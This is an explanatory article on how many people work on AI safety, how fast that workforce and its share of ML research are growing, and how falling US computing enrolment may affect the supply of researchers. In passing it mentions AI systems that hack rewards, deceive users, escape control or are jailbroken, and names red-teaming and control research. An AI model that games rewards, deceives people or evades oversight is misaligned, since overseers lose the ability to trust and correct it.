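# Careers and the growth of machine learning: how enrolment and hiring shape who works on AI safety

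## What do "machine learning" and "AI safety" mean as fields of work?

Machine learning (ML) is the part of computer science that builds systems that learn from data, and nearly all current artificial intelligence (AI) comes from it. AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems. It is still a small occupation compared with ML, which large numbers of people study and work in, and it draws most of its technical researchers from ML. If many more students take up ML, or if companies hire most of them straight out of their degrees, this also affects the AI safety workforce.

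### Machine learning and its growth up to 2020

Arthur Samuel, a computer scientist at IBM, coined the term "machine learning" in 1959. He had written a program that played checkers and improved with practice, whereas an ordinary program only follows the rules its programmer wrote down. Most modern systems learn using neural networks, which are layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a numerical strength, or weight. During training, the computer works through examples and gradually adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. The finished network follows rules that no programmer wrote and that people often can't work out by inspecting it.

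Machine learning was a specialist field for decades. NeurIPS, the best-known ML conference, began in 1987 and still drew only 1,354 people in 2010, according to its organisers (NeurIPS, 2025). From about 2012 neural networks began to beat older methods at recognising images and speech, and attendance rose to 5,231 in 2016 and 13,000 in 2019. About 26,400 people registered in 2025. Enrolment in introductory ML courses in the United States rose fivefold between 2012 and 2017, according to figures from the AI Index, a yearly collection of AI statistics, reported in *Intro AI, Machine Learning Courses Wooing More Students* (Schaffhauser, 2018). Computer science as a whole grew more slowly. North American doctoral universities produced more than 28,000 new bachelor's graduates in the subject in 2019, around three times the number in 2010, according to the Computing Research Association's *The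 AI Index* (2021).

These historical figures measure different things. A conference attendee may be a recruiter, and a computer science degree may include very little ML. The figures are good evidence that the number of people with some ML training grew several times over in a decade, but the exact multiple is uncertain.

In 2018 more than 60% of new AI PhDs in North America went to industry, up from 20% in 2004, according to *The AI Index 2019 Annual Report* (Perrault, Shoham and colleagues, 2019). Some of the companies that hired them are now frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. California SB 53 (2025, AGORA copy), a law on the largest AI models, defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A "large" frontier developer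 also has yearly revenue above $500 million.

Much of the work at these companies is capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems more able. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that more than 30 countries and international organisations helped guide, defines capabilities as the tasks a system can perform and how competently it performs them. Most ML jobs, at these companies and elsewhere, have no particular connection with safety.

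### The broad and the narrow sense of AI safety

People use "AI safety" in two senses, and anyone who counts the field has to choose between them.

Suppose a bank uses an ML model to decide who gets a loan, and a researcher finds and fixes a flaw that makes the model turn people down because of their race. In the broad sense, this work is AI safety, because it reduces a harm that an AI system causes. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) defines the broad sense this way: a research project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. This definition includes work on fairness, as in the loan example, robustness (whether a system keeps working when its inputs are noisy, unfamiliar or hostile), explanation (whether people can find out why a system gave the answer it did) and privacy.

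In the narrow sense, AI safety concerns catastrophe, which excludes the loan model. The *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* (2023), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, covers research on how AI could cause a disaster that "permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential", with human extinction as the main example. Burden (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, adds that such risks are more likely to come from future systems with greater abilities than from present ones. Most narrow definitions set the bar lower than extinction. The California law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than a billion dollars of damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack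 or serious crime that the AI system commits without meaningful human oversight, or a system that escapes its developer's or user's control, usually called "loss of control".

The number of papers counted as AI safety research depends on which sense of the term is used. ETO, the Emerging Technology Observatory, which tracks AI research for a think tank at Georgetown University, had analysts label articles as safety or not and then trained a classifier to imitate them. Its deliberately broad definition includes robustness, explanation, bias and the alignment of AI systems with human intentions, but leaves out most work on privacy and tends to leave out public policy. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to sort conference papers into safety, ethics, reliability and general ML, giving each paper one label and reserving the safety label for work on highly capable systems and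 catastrophic risk. A paper on helping an ordinary image classifier handle blurred photographs therefore counts as safety for ETO and as reliability for Silva. Neither label is a mistake, since ETO warns that no accepted standard exists and that its own figures are estimates.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and found that the largest group dealt with noise and outliers in data, which has little to do with human extinction. They take this as a reason to define the field broadly. But the result depends partly on how they searched. They looked for words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and left out the online forums where many people who worry about catastrophe publish their work. The review shows that a large body of ordinary engineering is called safety work, but it can't show how the whole field divides.

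The boundary can move even within a single series of reports. Bengio and colleagues limited their 2026 edition to risks that arise with the most capable systems, whereas their 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. People disagree about which sense the field should adopt. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue for the broad one, while the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Albergotti's *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (2024), wants the project of "having AIs not kill everyone" to have its own name.

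### What safety researchers do

Technical safety research is the part of AI safety done with mathematics, code and experiments on models. *AI safety technical research*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes a spectrum from empirical to theoretical work. Empirical researchers work directly with current models. They might build and run a test for whether a model can deceive its users, then try out a remedy. Theoretical researchers reason about systems that don't exist yet, often by proving theorems about properties a safe system should have. The guide also distinguishes research leads, who propose projects and set direction, from contributors, who carry out the projects and in empirical work are often software engineers. The vast majority of leads have a PhD.

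AI governance is the part of AI safety that deals with laws, institutions and company rules. People enter it from law, economics and political science as well as from ML. 80,000 Hours lists it as a separate career path, along with field-building, which means recruiting, training, funding or connecting people in a research field. Neither kind of work produces many ML conference papers, so counting papers leaves out most of the people who do it.

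Safety research can be hard to distinguish from capabilities research. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people compare a model's answers, and training then rewards the model for the kind of answer they preferred. Safety researchers developed the method to make systems behave as people intend, but it also made chatbots far more useful, and so easier to sell. 80,000 Hours warns its readers that some researchers think certain lines of safety work make a catastrophe more likely, so a job title with "safety" in it does not by itself show that the work reduces risk.

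### How AI safety became an occupation

In the 2000s only a handful of people worked on AI safety for a living, at small institutes. Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000; it later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in Berkeley. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field to these two thinkers and their concern with AI that would far exceed human intelligence. Their arguments were largely philosophical and gave ML students of the time little to test experimentally.

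That changed around 2016, when a group of ML researchers published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper that turned the general worry into five research problems:

- side effects, where a system does damage on the way to its goal
- reward hacking, where it finds a way to score well without doing the task
- scalable oversight, or how to supervise a system when checking all of its work would cost too much
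- safe exploration, or how a system can try new actions without disaster
- distributional shift, where the world differs from the training data

ML researchers could work on all of these with the tools they already had. In the same year, Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, and other academics founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. Companies formed their own safety teams. But the field stayed small. By Silva's narrow definition, safety made up 0.5% of the papers accepted by ten leading AI conferences in 2020, about 35 of nearly 7,000. The share has since risen to 6.4%. 80,000 Hours estimated in 2022 that around 300 people worked on technical ways to reduce existential risk from AI.

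Governments became employers in AI safety in November 2023, when Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute around the time of a summit at Bletchley Park. Japan, Canada, South Korea and others agreed to join them in a network in May 2024. In 2025 the British institute became the AI Security Institute and the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

A safety researcher can work for a company, a university, a nonprofit or a government. Companies have the newest models and the computing power to study them, and they pay the most. Universities train the PhD students whom other employers want to hire, and their professors can choose their own questions. Among the nonprofits, METR tests models for dangerous abilities, Redwood Research works on keeping control of systems that may be unsafe, and the Alignment Research Center does theoretical research. Government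 institutes evaluate models and advise ministers and officials.

People move between these employers. Paul Christiano, one of the main developers of reinforcement learning from human feedback, took a PhD at Berkeley, led a team at OpenAI, founded the Alignment Research Center and worked at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the American AI safety institute.

### The talent pipeline

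The path into AI safety has several stages, and people leave at each one. Students take up ML or a related subject, and some graduate. A fraction of the graduates seriously consider working on safety. Some of those find training, often through a fellowship, a paid and mentored research placement lasting weeks or months. Some trainees get jobs, and after a few years some employees become mentors, experienced researchers who supervise newcomers. A stage's conversion rate is the share of people at that stage who reach the next.

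The number of new employees in a year is then the size of the pool multiplied by the conversion rate at each stage:

entrants = pool × share who consider safety × share of those who train × share of trainees hired

As an invented example, if 50,000 people graduate with ML skills, 4% of them consider safety, 25% of those find a training place and 30% of trainees get jobs, the field gains 50,000 × 0.04 × 0.25 × 0.30 = 150 people. Doubling any one factor doubles the result, so training half of the interested graduates instead of a quarter would add as many researchers as doubling the number of ML graduates. If only the number of ML graduates grows, the number entering safety grows in proportion and stays at 0.3% of new ML graduates.

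That arithmetic treats the rates as independent, but they probably aren't. If the number of trainees doubles from 500 to 1,000 while employers still have only 150 places, the share who get jobs falls from 30% to 15%, and the field still gains 150 people. Something like this may already be happening, since 80,000 Hours attributes the difficulty of getting technical safety jobs to a shortage of managers. The number of mentors similarly limits how many people can enter training, because each mentor can supervise only a few trainees and it takes years to become a mentor. Growth in hiring therefore determines, after a delay, how many people the field can train.

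The chain also leaves out people who enter from other fields and people who leave. 80,000 Hours has seen exceptionally talented people move into safety from other quantitative fields, sometimes in less than a year, so the pool includes working engineers, physicists and mathematicians as well as each year's graduates. If the field gains 150 researchers in a year and loses 100 to capabilities research or other work, it grows by 50.

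## How many people work on AI safety, and is their share growing?

About 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, according to the most detailed public count, and the true number was probably higher. The field is clearly growing, but it is unclear whether it is growing faster than the rest of machine learning. Safety papers make up a quickly rising share of papers at the leading ML conferences, but on one reading of the headcounts, the number of safety staff is growing more slowly than the number of other AI staff. Nobody keeps a register of safety researchers, so each figure depends on who compiled it and how they defined safety.

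### McAleese's headcount

The figure of 1,100 comes from Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). He counted full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people who each work half-time on safety count as one. He found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated the number at each from its team page, LinkedIn and recent publications. He calls each estimate "an intuitive guess". At companies like Google DeepMind, where most employees don't work on safety, he looked for teams that work only on safety and estimated their size from their research. He then used the year each organisation opened to work out a total for every year from 2010 to 2025, and fitted a curve to the totals.

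He arrived at 604 technical FTEs in 67 active organisations, an average of nine each. He found about 500 more in non-technical work, which for him covers governance, advocacy, forecasting and grant-making. McAleese (2022), in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, had used much the same approach three years earlier and found 277 technical and 86 non-technical researchers, which he rounded to 300 and 100. Some of the technical entries changed a good deal between the two counts:

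| Organisation | 2022 count | 2025 count |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 15 | 40 |
| Google DeepMind | 20 | 30 |
| OpenAI | 20 | 15 |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | 25 | 10 |
| UK AI Security Institute | not yet open | 50 |
| METR | not yet open | 31 |
| People outside the listed organisations | 80 | no entry |
| All technical FTEs | 277 | 604 |

In 2022 McAleese also gave a range for each organisation. The low ends add up to 99 technical researchers and the high ends to 558. That exaggerates the uncertainty if the errors are independent, because some guesses will be too high and others too low, but not if the errors share a cause, for instance if team pages generally leave people out. The 2025 count has no ranges, and small mistakes change its total. A reader noticed that Apart Research appeared twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other. An earlier version of the count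 totalled 620, and the corrected one totals 604.

### How fast is the headcount growing?

The number of people working on AI safety grew from 400 to 1,100 in three years, or about 40% a year. The curve McAleese fitted to the technical totals rises by only 21% a year. Part of the gap arises because the 40% figure also includes non-technical staff, who grew from 100 to 500, or 71% a year. Technical staff grew from 300 to 600, or 26% a year.

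The rest of the gap has more to do with how he reconstructed the past. In the 2025 analysis he gave each organisation its present size in every year since it opened. Google DeepMind opened in 2010 and has 30 safety FTEs in his table, so it adds 30 to the total for 2010. This makes the early totals too high and understates the growth since then. One commenter who had been around the field in 2015 guessed that at most 30 people were doing this kind of research then, against about 50 in the reconstruction. McAleese agreed that 50 was too high and gave the constant sizes as the reason.

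The 2016 estimate has a large effect on the growth rate. His table adds up to 108 technical FTEs for 2016, and growth from 108 to 604 in nine years is 21% a year. In the 2022 analysis, he assumed that organisations grew steadily from nothing to their present size, which put the 2016 figure below 50. Growth from 50 to 604 over the same nine years is 32% a year.

Comparing the two counts directly avoids the reconstruction, but he made a longer list the second time. Twelve of the non-technical organisations in the 2025 table, with 123 FTEs between them, existed by 2022 but are missing from that year's table. They include the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which work on many social effects of AI besides catastrophe. The entry for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, in Cambridge, rose from 4 to 25. A researcher there replied that perhaps a quarter of its work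 was relevant to the risks from advanced AI, which would put it at about 6. So a good part of the fivefold growth in non-technical staff comes from a change in who was counted.

One change in the technical count makes growth look slower rather than faster. The 2022 total included 80 people outside the listed organisations, among them independent researchers and PhD students. McAleese found them by going through six months of authors on the Alignment Forum, a website where safety researchers post their work. The 2025 table has no such entry. Without these 80 people in the 2022 total, technical staff grew from 197 to 604, or 45% a year, though the 2025 figure again covers a longer list of organisations.

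About 30% a year seems the best estimate of growth in technical staff. The unadjusted totals of 277 and 604 give 30%, the corrected starting point for 2016 gives 32%, and the curve that McAleese fitted in 2022 rose by 28% a year. He also cited an estimate by Benjamin Todd, a founder of 80,000 Hours, that the number of technical researchers had grown from about 30 in 2017 to 100 in 2022, which is 27% a year. Todd's total for 2022 is about a third of McAleese's, but their growth rates are similar.

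### Who the count leaves out

A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) said the centre had about 18 technical FTEs, so the 10 in the 2025 table was a major undercount. More broadly, the researcher argued that McAleese had really counted the people working at AI safety organisations. Many academics do safety research, sometimes full-time, without calling themselves safety researchers or belonging to a safety organisation, and the list omitted several Chinese groups. McAleese agreed with much of this. He said his total would leave out, for example, someone who splits their time between testing language models on ordinary benchmarks and developing alignment methods.

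Another commenter argued that McAleese's latest total was probably 50–100% too low, which would mean roughly 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs. McAleese's figures for past years had all risen between his two counts, and the commenter took this as a sign that he kept finding people who had been in the field for years and would find more. McAleese replied that he had added organisations to the list but had also changed his assumption about their past sizes. The changed assumption raises the old figures even if he had overlooked no one, so the extrapolation is shaky. Later evidence from the companies still suggests that the total was too low.

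McAleese credited OpenAI with 15 technical safety FTEs. In 2026, during Elon Musk's court case against Sam Altman, Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's board, said about 200 people worked on safety there. *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026) lists the teams he described. One builds guardrails and evaluations, one handles the company's framework for severe risks, one trains models to act in line with human values, and one writes the document that sets out how models should behave. Others carry out investigations. Most of these people do useful safety work that a researcher judging by published papers would miss.

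A much narrower definition gives a number close to McAleese's. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, reported a former researcher's estimate that about 30 people at the company had once worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match humans across most intellectual work, and that only 16 remained by August 2024. So OpenAI has about 15 or about 200 safety staff, depending almost entirely on whether the total includes the people who test and police current products.

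The only 2026 figure that covers several companies is a "rough estimate" in Olson's Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026). Olson counted about 373 full-time safety staff, or 3.4% of the more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, according to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column. Olson did not say which jobs count as safety. The share also differs greatly between companies. xAI had only "two or three" people on safety in January 2026, according to a Washington Post report that Encode, an AI policy group, has cited.

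McAleese estimated that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had 85 technical FTEs combined. Replacing those 85 with Olson's 373 would raise his technical total from 604 to about 890. That is too high for researchers alone, because the 373 probably include policy and product-safety staff. But some of the difference must be real. A commenter on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* thought Google DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40 people, and McAleese said he might have underestimated fast-growing companies.

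Estimates also differ in whether they count support staff. In January 2023, 80,000 Hours estimated that around 400 people worked directly on preventing an AI catastrophe, with a 90% chance that the true figure was between 200 and 1,000. It also estimated, with high uncertainty, that about 800 more worked in complementary roles (*New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people*). The total of about 1,200 is more than McAleese found two and a half years later. Longterm Wiki's *Safety Spending at Scale* repeats an estimate of "a few thousand people" working on major AI risks of all kinds, including people who don't work on the risk of AI systems seeking power.

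By late April 2026, nobody had published a reliable headcount for the year that covered every kind of employer. Anyone compiling one would have to decide how to count fellows, since fellowship programmes expect to train more than 2,000 people in 2026 and someone on a three-month placement is only a quarter of a full-time equivalent. For 2025, around 1,100 is a reasonable minimum for the number of people at dedicated organisations and on company safety teams. Including university researchers and the wider company teams might raise the total to 2,000, but that is a guess.

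### The share of AI research articles

Papers are easier to count than people, and ETO has tracked safety's share of AI papers for several years, using its broad definition of safety. ETO's *The state of global AI research* put the number of AI articles published between 2017 and 2022 at about 1.2 million, and its *The state of global AI safety research* found about 30,000 safety articles from the same years. ETO gives the share as 2%, although these rounded totals come to 2.5%. The next edition, *Still a drop in the bucket*, found about 45,000 safety articles published between 2018 and 2023, again about 2% of AI articles.

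The 2026 update, with data up to 2024, suggests that about 2.8% of AI articles were on safety. According to ETO, American organisations contributed to 11,829 safety articles between 2019 and 2024, or 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* says that nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine made up roughly 10% of AI research, which implies about 2 million AI articles. This is not good evidence of an increase from 2%, because ETO improved its database and changed how it classifies research between the editions.

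A steady 2% can also hide growth, because each edition pools six years of articles. Between 2017 and 2022, the number of safety articles more than quadrupled, growing by 315%, while AI research as a whole slightly more than doubled. The annual safety share must therefore have risen over the period, and could have nearly doubled, even though the six-year average was about 2%.

ETO's classifier also introduces some error. The team wrote simple rules to predict the analysts' labels from keywords and features such as publication year. It kept a rule if at least 74% of the articles it selected were about safety, then used the remaining rules to label a much larger set of articles for training the final classifier. The 74% threshold applies to each rule, and the final classifier may be more or less accurate. ETO warns that the classifier sometimes mistakes other research for safety work.

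The table below shows figures by country for 2019 to 2024. An article with authors in two countries counts for both, and the last column covers the most-cited 10% of articles.

| Country | Safety articles | Growth, 2019–2024 | Share of all safety articles | Share of most-cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 21% | 30% |
| China | 6,772 | 365% | 12% | 16% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 139% | 5% | 5% |
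| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% | 4% | 6% |
| India | 2,327 | 1,481% | 4% | 2% |
| Canada | 1,486 | 137% | 3% | 4% |
| Australia | 1,186 | 177% | 2% | 4% |

American output grew more slowly than that of any other country in ETO's top ten, while China's more than quadrupled. India's output grew fastest, but its articles average 13 citations, against 48 for American ones. The US share of safety articles is 21%, down from 30% in the previous edition, though some of the drop may come from the new data on authors' affiliations. The figures also leave out articles published only in Chinese, so they understate China's output by an unknown amount.

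ETO's ranking of companies shows how broad its definition of AI safety is. The ten companies with the most safety articles include Microsoft, IBM, Amazon and Robert Bosch, the German maker of car parts, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI. The definition covers research on whether an image classifier will recognise a pedestrian in the rain, which Bosch has good reason to study. The 2% figure is therefore of little use to someone mainly worried about human extinction, though it does show that safety is a small part of AI research even when defined broadly.

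### Safety papers at the main conferences

A 2026 study of the three largest ML conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, used a much narrower definition and found very fast growth. The researchers used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to sort all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 into four groups, based on their titles and abstracts. The groups were safety (misalignment and risks from frontier models); truthfulness, reliability and explanation; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. The model put 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, in the safety group.

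| Year | Safety share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The share rose about 25-fold in seven years, most sharply between 2023 and 2024. The 2026 figure leaves out NeurIPS, which is held at the end of the year, but the three conferences have had similar shares, so its absence probably makes little difference. Silva's count of ten conferences found a similar rise, from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4%. This supports the trend, but both studies relied on language models and similar categories, so they could share the same mistakes.

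The boundary between the safety group and its neighbours is unclear. A paper on why chatbots invent facts might belong under safety or under truthfulness, and it is often hard to tell which from the abstract. The researchers adjusted their instructions to the model until they thought the sorting was fair. They published the instructions and the model's reasoning for each paper, so anyone who disagrees can check particular cases.

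Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network, is the largest topic, with 657 papers. The next largest are training methods for alignment (457), robustness against inputs designed to fool a model (298) and red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses (286). These four topics account for almost three quarters of the safety papers. Robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Some subjects that safety organisations discuss often have very few papers. Control, which aims to keep AI systems from doing harm even if they are trying to, has 9, and "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately give a flaw so they can study it, have 5.

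The researchers then searched the full texts for links to any of the safety organisations, training programmes and funders on a list. They found a link in about 600 of the roughly 2,300 papers they could retrieve. Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, followed by the Long-Term Future Fund with 10 and the Future of Life Institute with 8. Authors from Google DeepMind worked on 107 papers, from OpenAI on 74 and from Anthropic on 51. When the researchers credited each paper only to the organisation that seemed to have led it, the fellowship programme MATS came first with 48, narrowly ahead of the Montreal institute Mila and Google DeepMind.

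In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to one of these organisations or funders. In 2026, 150 of 954 (16%) did. The researchers estimate that the search missed about a tenth of the affiliations, which is far too few to change the overall result. Most of the recent growth has come from people whom the safety organisations neither employ nor fund.

### How a growing field can have a shrinking share

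The number of safety researchers can rise every year while their share of all AI researchers falls. Suppose safety grows at a yearly rate g and AI as a whole at a rate m. After one year the number of safety researchers has been multiplied by (1 + g) and the number of all AI researchers by (1 + m), so the share changes by the ratio of the two. After t years the share is

s(t) = s(0) × ((1 + g) / (1 + m))^t

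where s(0) is the share at the start. Strictly, m is the growth rate of everyone in AI, including safety researchers, but while safety is only a few per cent of the total, the growth rate of everyone else is almost the same.

One commenter on McAleese's 2025 analysis estimated that capabilities research was growing by 30–40% a year, partly because several frontier companies had more than tripled in size. If the rest of AI grows at the midpoint of that range, 35%, and safety grows at McAleese's fitted rate of 21%, safety's share falls by about 10% a year (1.21/1.35 ≈ 0.896) and halves in ln 2 / ln(1.35/1.21) ≈ 6.3 years. Over that time, the number of safety researchers more than triples, while the number of other AI researchers grows almost sevenfold.

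This result is sensitive to both rates, and neither is well known:

| Growth of safety | Growth of the rest of AI | What happens to the safety share |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | 35% | halves in 6.3 years |
| 30% | 35% | halves in 18 years |
| 40% | 35% | doubles in 19 years |
| 21% | 15% | doubles in 14 years |

The first row uses the fitted rate, which is probably too low for the reasons given above. At 30% a year the share is still falling, but so slowly that a small error in either rate could reverse the result. The last row uses a lower rate for AI as a whole, roughly enough for research to double in five years. ETO found that the number of AI articles slightly more than doubled between 2017 and 2022, but company staff may well grow faster than articles during a hiring boom. The claim that safety's share is falling is therefore much stronger when safety is compared with frontier companies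 than when it is compared with AI research generally.

The initial share of people working on safety is even less certain than the growth rates. Todd's 2022 estimate was about 100 technical safety researchers and more than 100,000 people working on capabilities, a share of 0.1%. McAleese agreed that safety researchers were outnumbered but thought the capabilities figure was far too high, because he would count only people who advance the state of the art.

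The same formula applies to conference papers, but the result is very different. Between 2019 and 2025, the number of safety papers grew by about 109% a year and the number of all accepted papers by 29%, so safety's share of accepted papers was multiplied by about 1.62 each year. Another six years at that pace would take the share past 100%, so the growth has to slow down. Part of the growth also reflects the very low base of nine papers in 2019. Even so, the classification would have to contain enormous errors for the share to have actually fallen.

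### Why the papers and the headcounts disagree

The conference study and McAleese's analysis cover different people. A doctoral student at an ordinary ML laboratory who writes one paper on jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety training) adds to the conference total but not to McAleese's, because the laboratory isn't a safety organisation. In 2026, 804 of the 954 papers had no traceable link to the safety organisations or their funders. If each of these took one person a year of full-time work, which is only a guess, they represent 804 FTEs. That is more than McAleese's technical total for 2025, which would include few of the people who wrote them.

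Some of the growth in papers also comes from a change in what ML researchers work on. In 2019 a robustness specialist might have studied how tiny changes to a photograph fool an image classifier. By 2025 the same person was more likely to study how odd prompts fool a chatbot. This move was very common, since ETO counted more than 130,000 articles on large language models between 2019 and 2024, with growth of 886% over the period. A narrow definition that reserves "safety" for frontier models would exclude the first project and include the second, although the researcher has not changed careers and may not care about catastrophe. ETO's broad definition includes both projects. Safety articles under that definition grew by about 33% a year between 2018 and 2023, far more slowly than the narrowly defined safety papers at the conferences. The two sets of papers differ in other ways, but we would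 expect this gap if many researchers had moved from one part of the broad field to another.

Researchers can also relabel their work as safety research without changing it. As safety becomes more popular with reviewers, funders and employers, authors have more reason to mention it in the abstract, and a language model that reads only the title and abstract may classify the paper as safety research because of that mention. Nobody has measured how often this happens. Experts could measure it by reading the full text of a sample of papers from 2019 and another from 2026, with the authors' statements about safety removed. If they found a much smaller rise in safety research than the language model did, relabelling would explain the difference.

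Like governance work, much technical research never becomes a conference paper. Many researchers publish on forums or company websites instead, which may be why control has so few papers at the conferences. People who test models inside companies before release may publish nothing. Even *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, which measures the safety share of the companies' own publications, warns that this share may not track what its author wants to know. Headcounts are a better measure of work that doesn't appear at conferences, provided that companies disclose who is on their safety teams and what those people do.

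## How does university enrolment affect the supply of safety researchers?

Fewer students are starting computer science degrees in the United States, but universities there have just awarded a record number of bachelor's degrees and doctorates in the subject, because the people graduating now enrolled several years ago, during the boom. The smaller intakes will probably mean fewer doctoral graduates in the early 2030s. The direct loss to AI safety should be small, because few of these graduates go into the field and a modest rise in the share who do would make up for it. Migration is harder to predict, and most new computer science doctoral students at the departments surveyed come from abroad.

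### How far has enrolment fallen?

The most detailed figures come from the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, a yearly survey of American and Canadian departments that award doctorates in computing. Of the 226 departments invited, 141 replied. Because a different set replies each year, the survey bases most of its trends on a fixed group that has reported every year since 2020. For doctorates, this group has 63 departments. For changes since 2024, the survey also uses a wider group of all departments that gave figures for both years, and it includes computer engineering and information science in that group.

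| Degree | New computer science students, fixed group | New students in all computing fields, wider group | Computer science degrees awarded, fixed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | down 12.9% | up 1.2% | 32,266 (up 12.8%) |
| Master's | down 10.3% | down 15.0% | 16,001 (down 2.8%) |
| Doctoral | down 15.0% | down 12.8% | 1,351 (up 16.1%) |

The figures for new students are for autumn 2025, and those for degrees are for the academic year 2024–25.

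According to the Computing Research Association, the intake of new doctoral students peaked at 1,714 in 2021 and was 1,446 in 2025, a fall of 15.6%. The intake fell by 15.0% between 2024 and 2025, so the 2024 intake must have been about 1,700 (1,446 / 0.85 ≈ 1,701). It had therefore almost returned to its peak by 2024, and nearly the whole fall happened in the following year. Even so, the 2025 intake was 17.8% larger than in 2020.

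The doctoral and master's figures fall in both groups, but the bachelor's figures conflict. Growth in information science or computer engineering and the different mix of departments could each explain part of the difference. The Computing Research Association reports that total bachelor's enrolment in the wider group fell by 3.1%, which suggests a mild decline at these universities.

The National Student Clearinghouse, a nonprofit that collects enrolment records from American colleges, tracks a broad subject group called computer and information science. In autumn 2025, undergraduate enrolment in this group at four-year institutions fell by 8.1%, to about 606,000, and graduate enrolment fell by 14.0%, to about 190,000, according to the Clearinghouse's *The Changing Landscape of Postsecondary Education* (2026). The computer science major alone fell by 11%, from 232,539 students in 2024 to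 206,442 in 2025, but was still much larger than in 2018, when it had 148,886, according to Clearinghouse figures in MarketWatch's *Colleges raced to build massive computer-science departments* (2026).

The decline continued in autumn 2026. Early figures in the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) show computer and information science enrolment down another 12.4% at four-year colleges, 12.3% at two-year colleges and 10.4% among graduate students. If these figures hold, undergraduate enrolment at four-year institutions has fallen by about 19% in two years (0.919 × 0.876 ≈ 0.81) and graduate enrolment by about 23% (0.860 × 0.896 ≈ 0.77). The final numbers will probably differ somewhat, because only about 46% of institutions had reported (Palmer and Knott, *Preliminary Enrollment Data Shows Slower Growth*, 2026).

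The 2026 figures don't separate doctoral students in computing from master's students. Across all subjects, master's enrolment fell by 3.7% and doctoral enrolment by only 0.5%. But total doctoral enrolment changes slowly because it includes everyone who started in the past five or six years, so a sharp cut in the 2026 intake could cause only a small drop in the total.

### Are students moving to AI degrees instead?

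Some students who would once have taken computer science now choose a degree in AI. American universities offered 193 bachelor's and 310 master's programmes in AI in 2025, according to eWeek's *AI Degree Programs Surge Nationwide, Data Shows*. Enrolment in the AI master's programme at the State University of New York at Buffalo grew from five students in 2020 to 103 in 2024. The chair of the computer science department at the University of California, San Diego, told TechSpot that about one in five applications to the department over two years were for its new AI major.

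These programmes are still uncommon at the departments that train researchers. The Computing Research Association's *Artificial Intelligence & Data Science Programs* reports that 16 of 135 departments had their own bachelor's degree in AI, another 25 were planning one, and only four had their own doctoral programme in AI. A student who wants to do AI research usually takes an ordinary computer science doctorate and specialises in AI. AI and ML already account for the largest share of new computing doctorates.

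The survey probably overstates the fall in computing enrolment because it misses some students on the new AI degrees. Of the 58 departments that answered a question about bachelor's degrees in AI, 36 said they left those degrees out of their survey figures, though some of the 36 may have no such degree to report.

The national figures have less of this problem, because the federal subject code for AI belongs to computer and information science. Most of the fall in these figures is real, even though data science, the other obvious place for the missing students to have gone, is growing quickly. Nearly 80,000 people were studying data science or data analytics in autumn 2025. Computer and information science lost about 84,000 students that year, made up of 53,000 undergraduates at four-year institutions and 31,000 graduate students. To absorb most of them, data science would have had to grow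 from nothing in a single year, and it was already an established subject.

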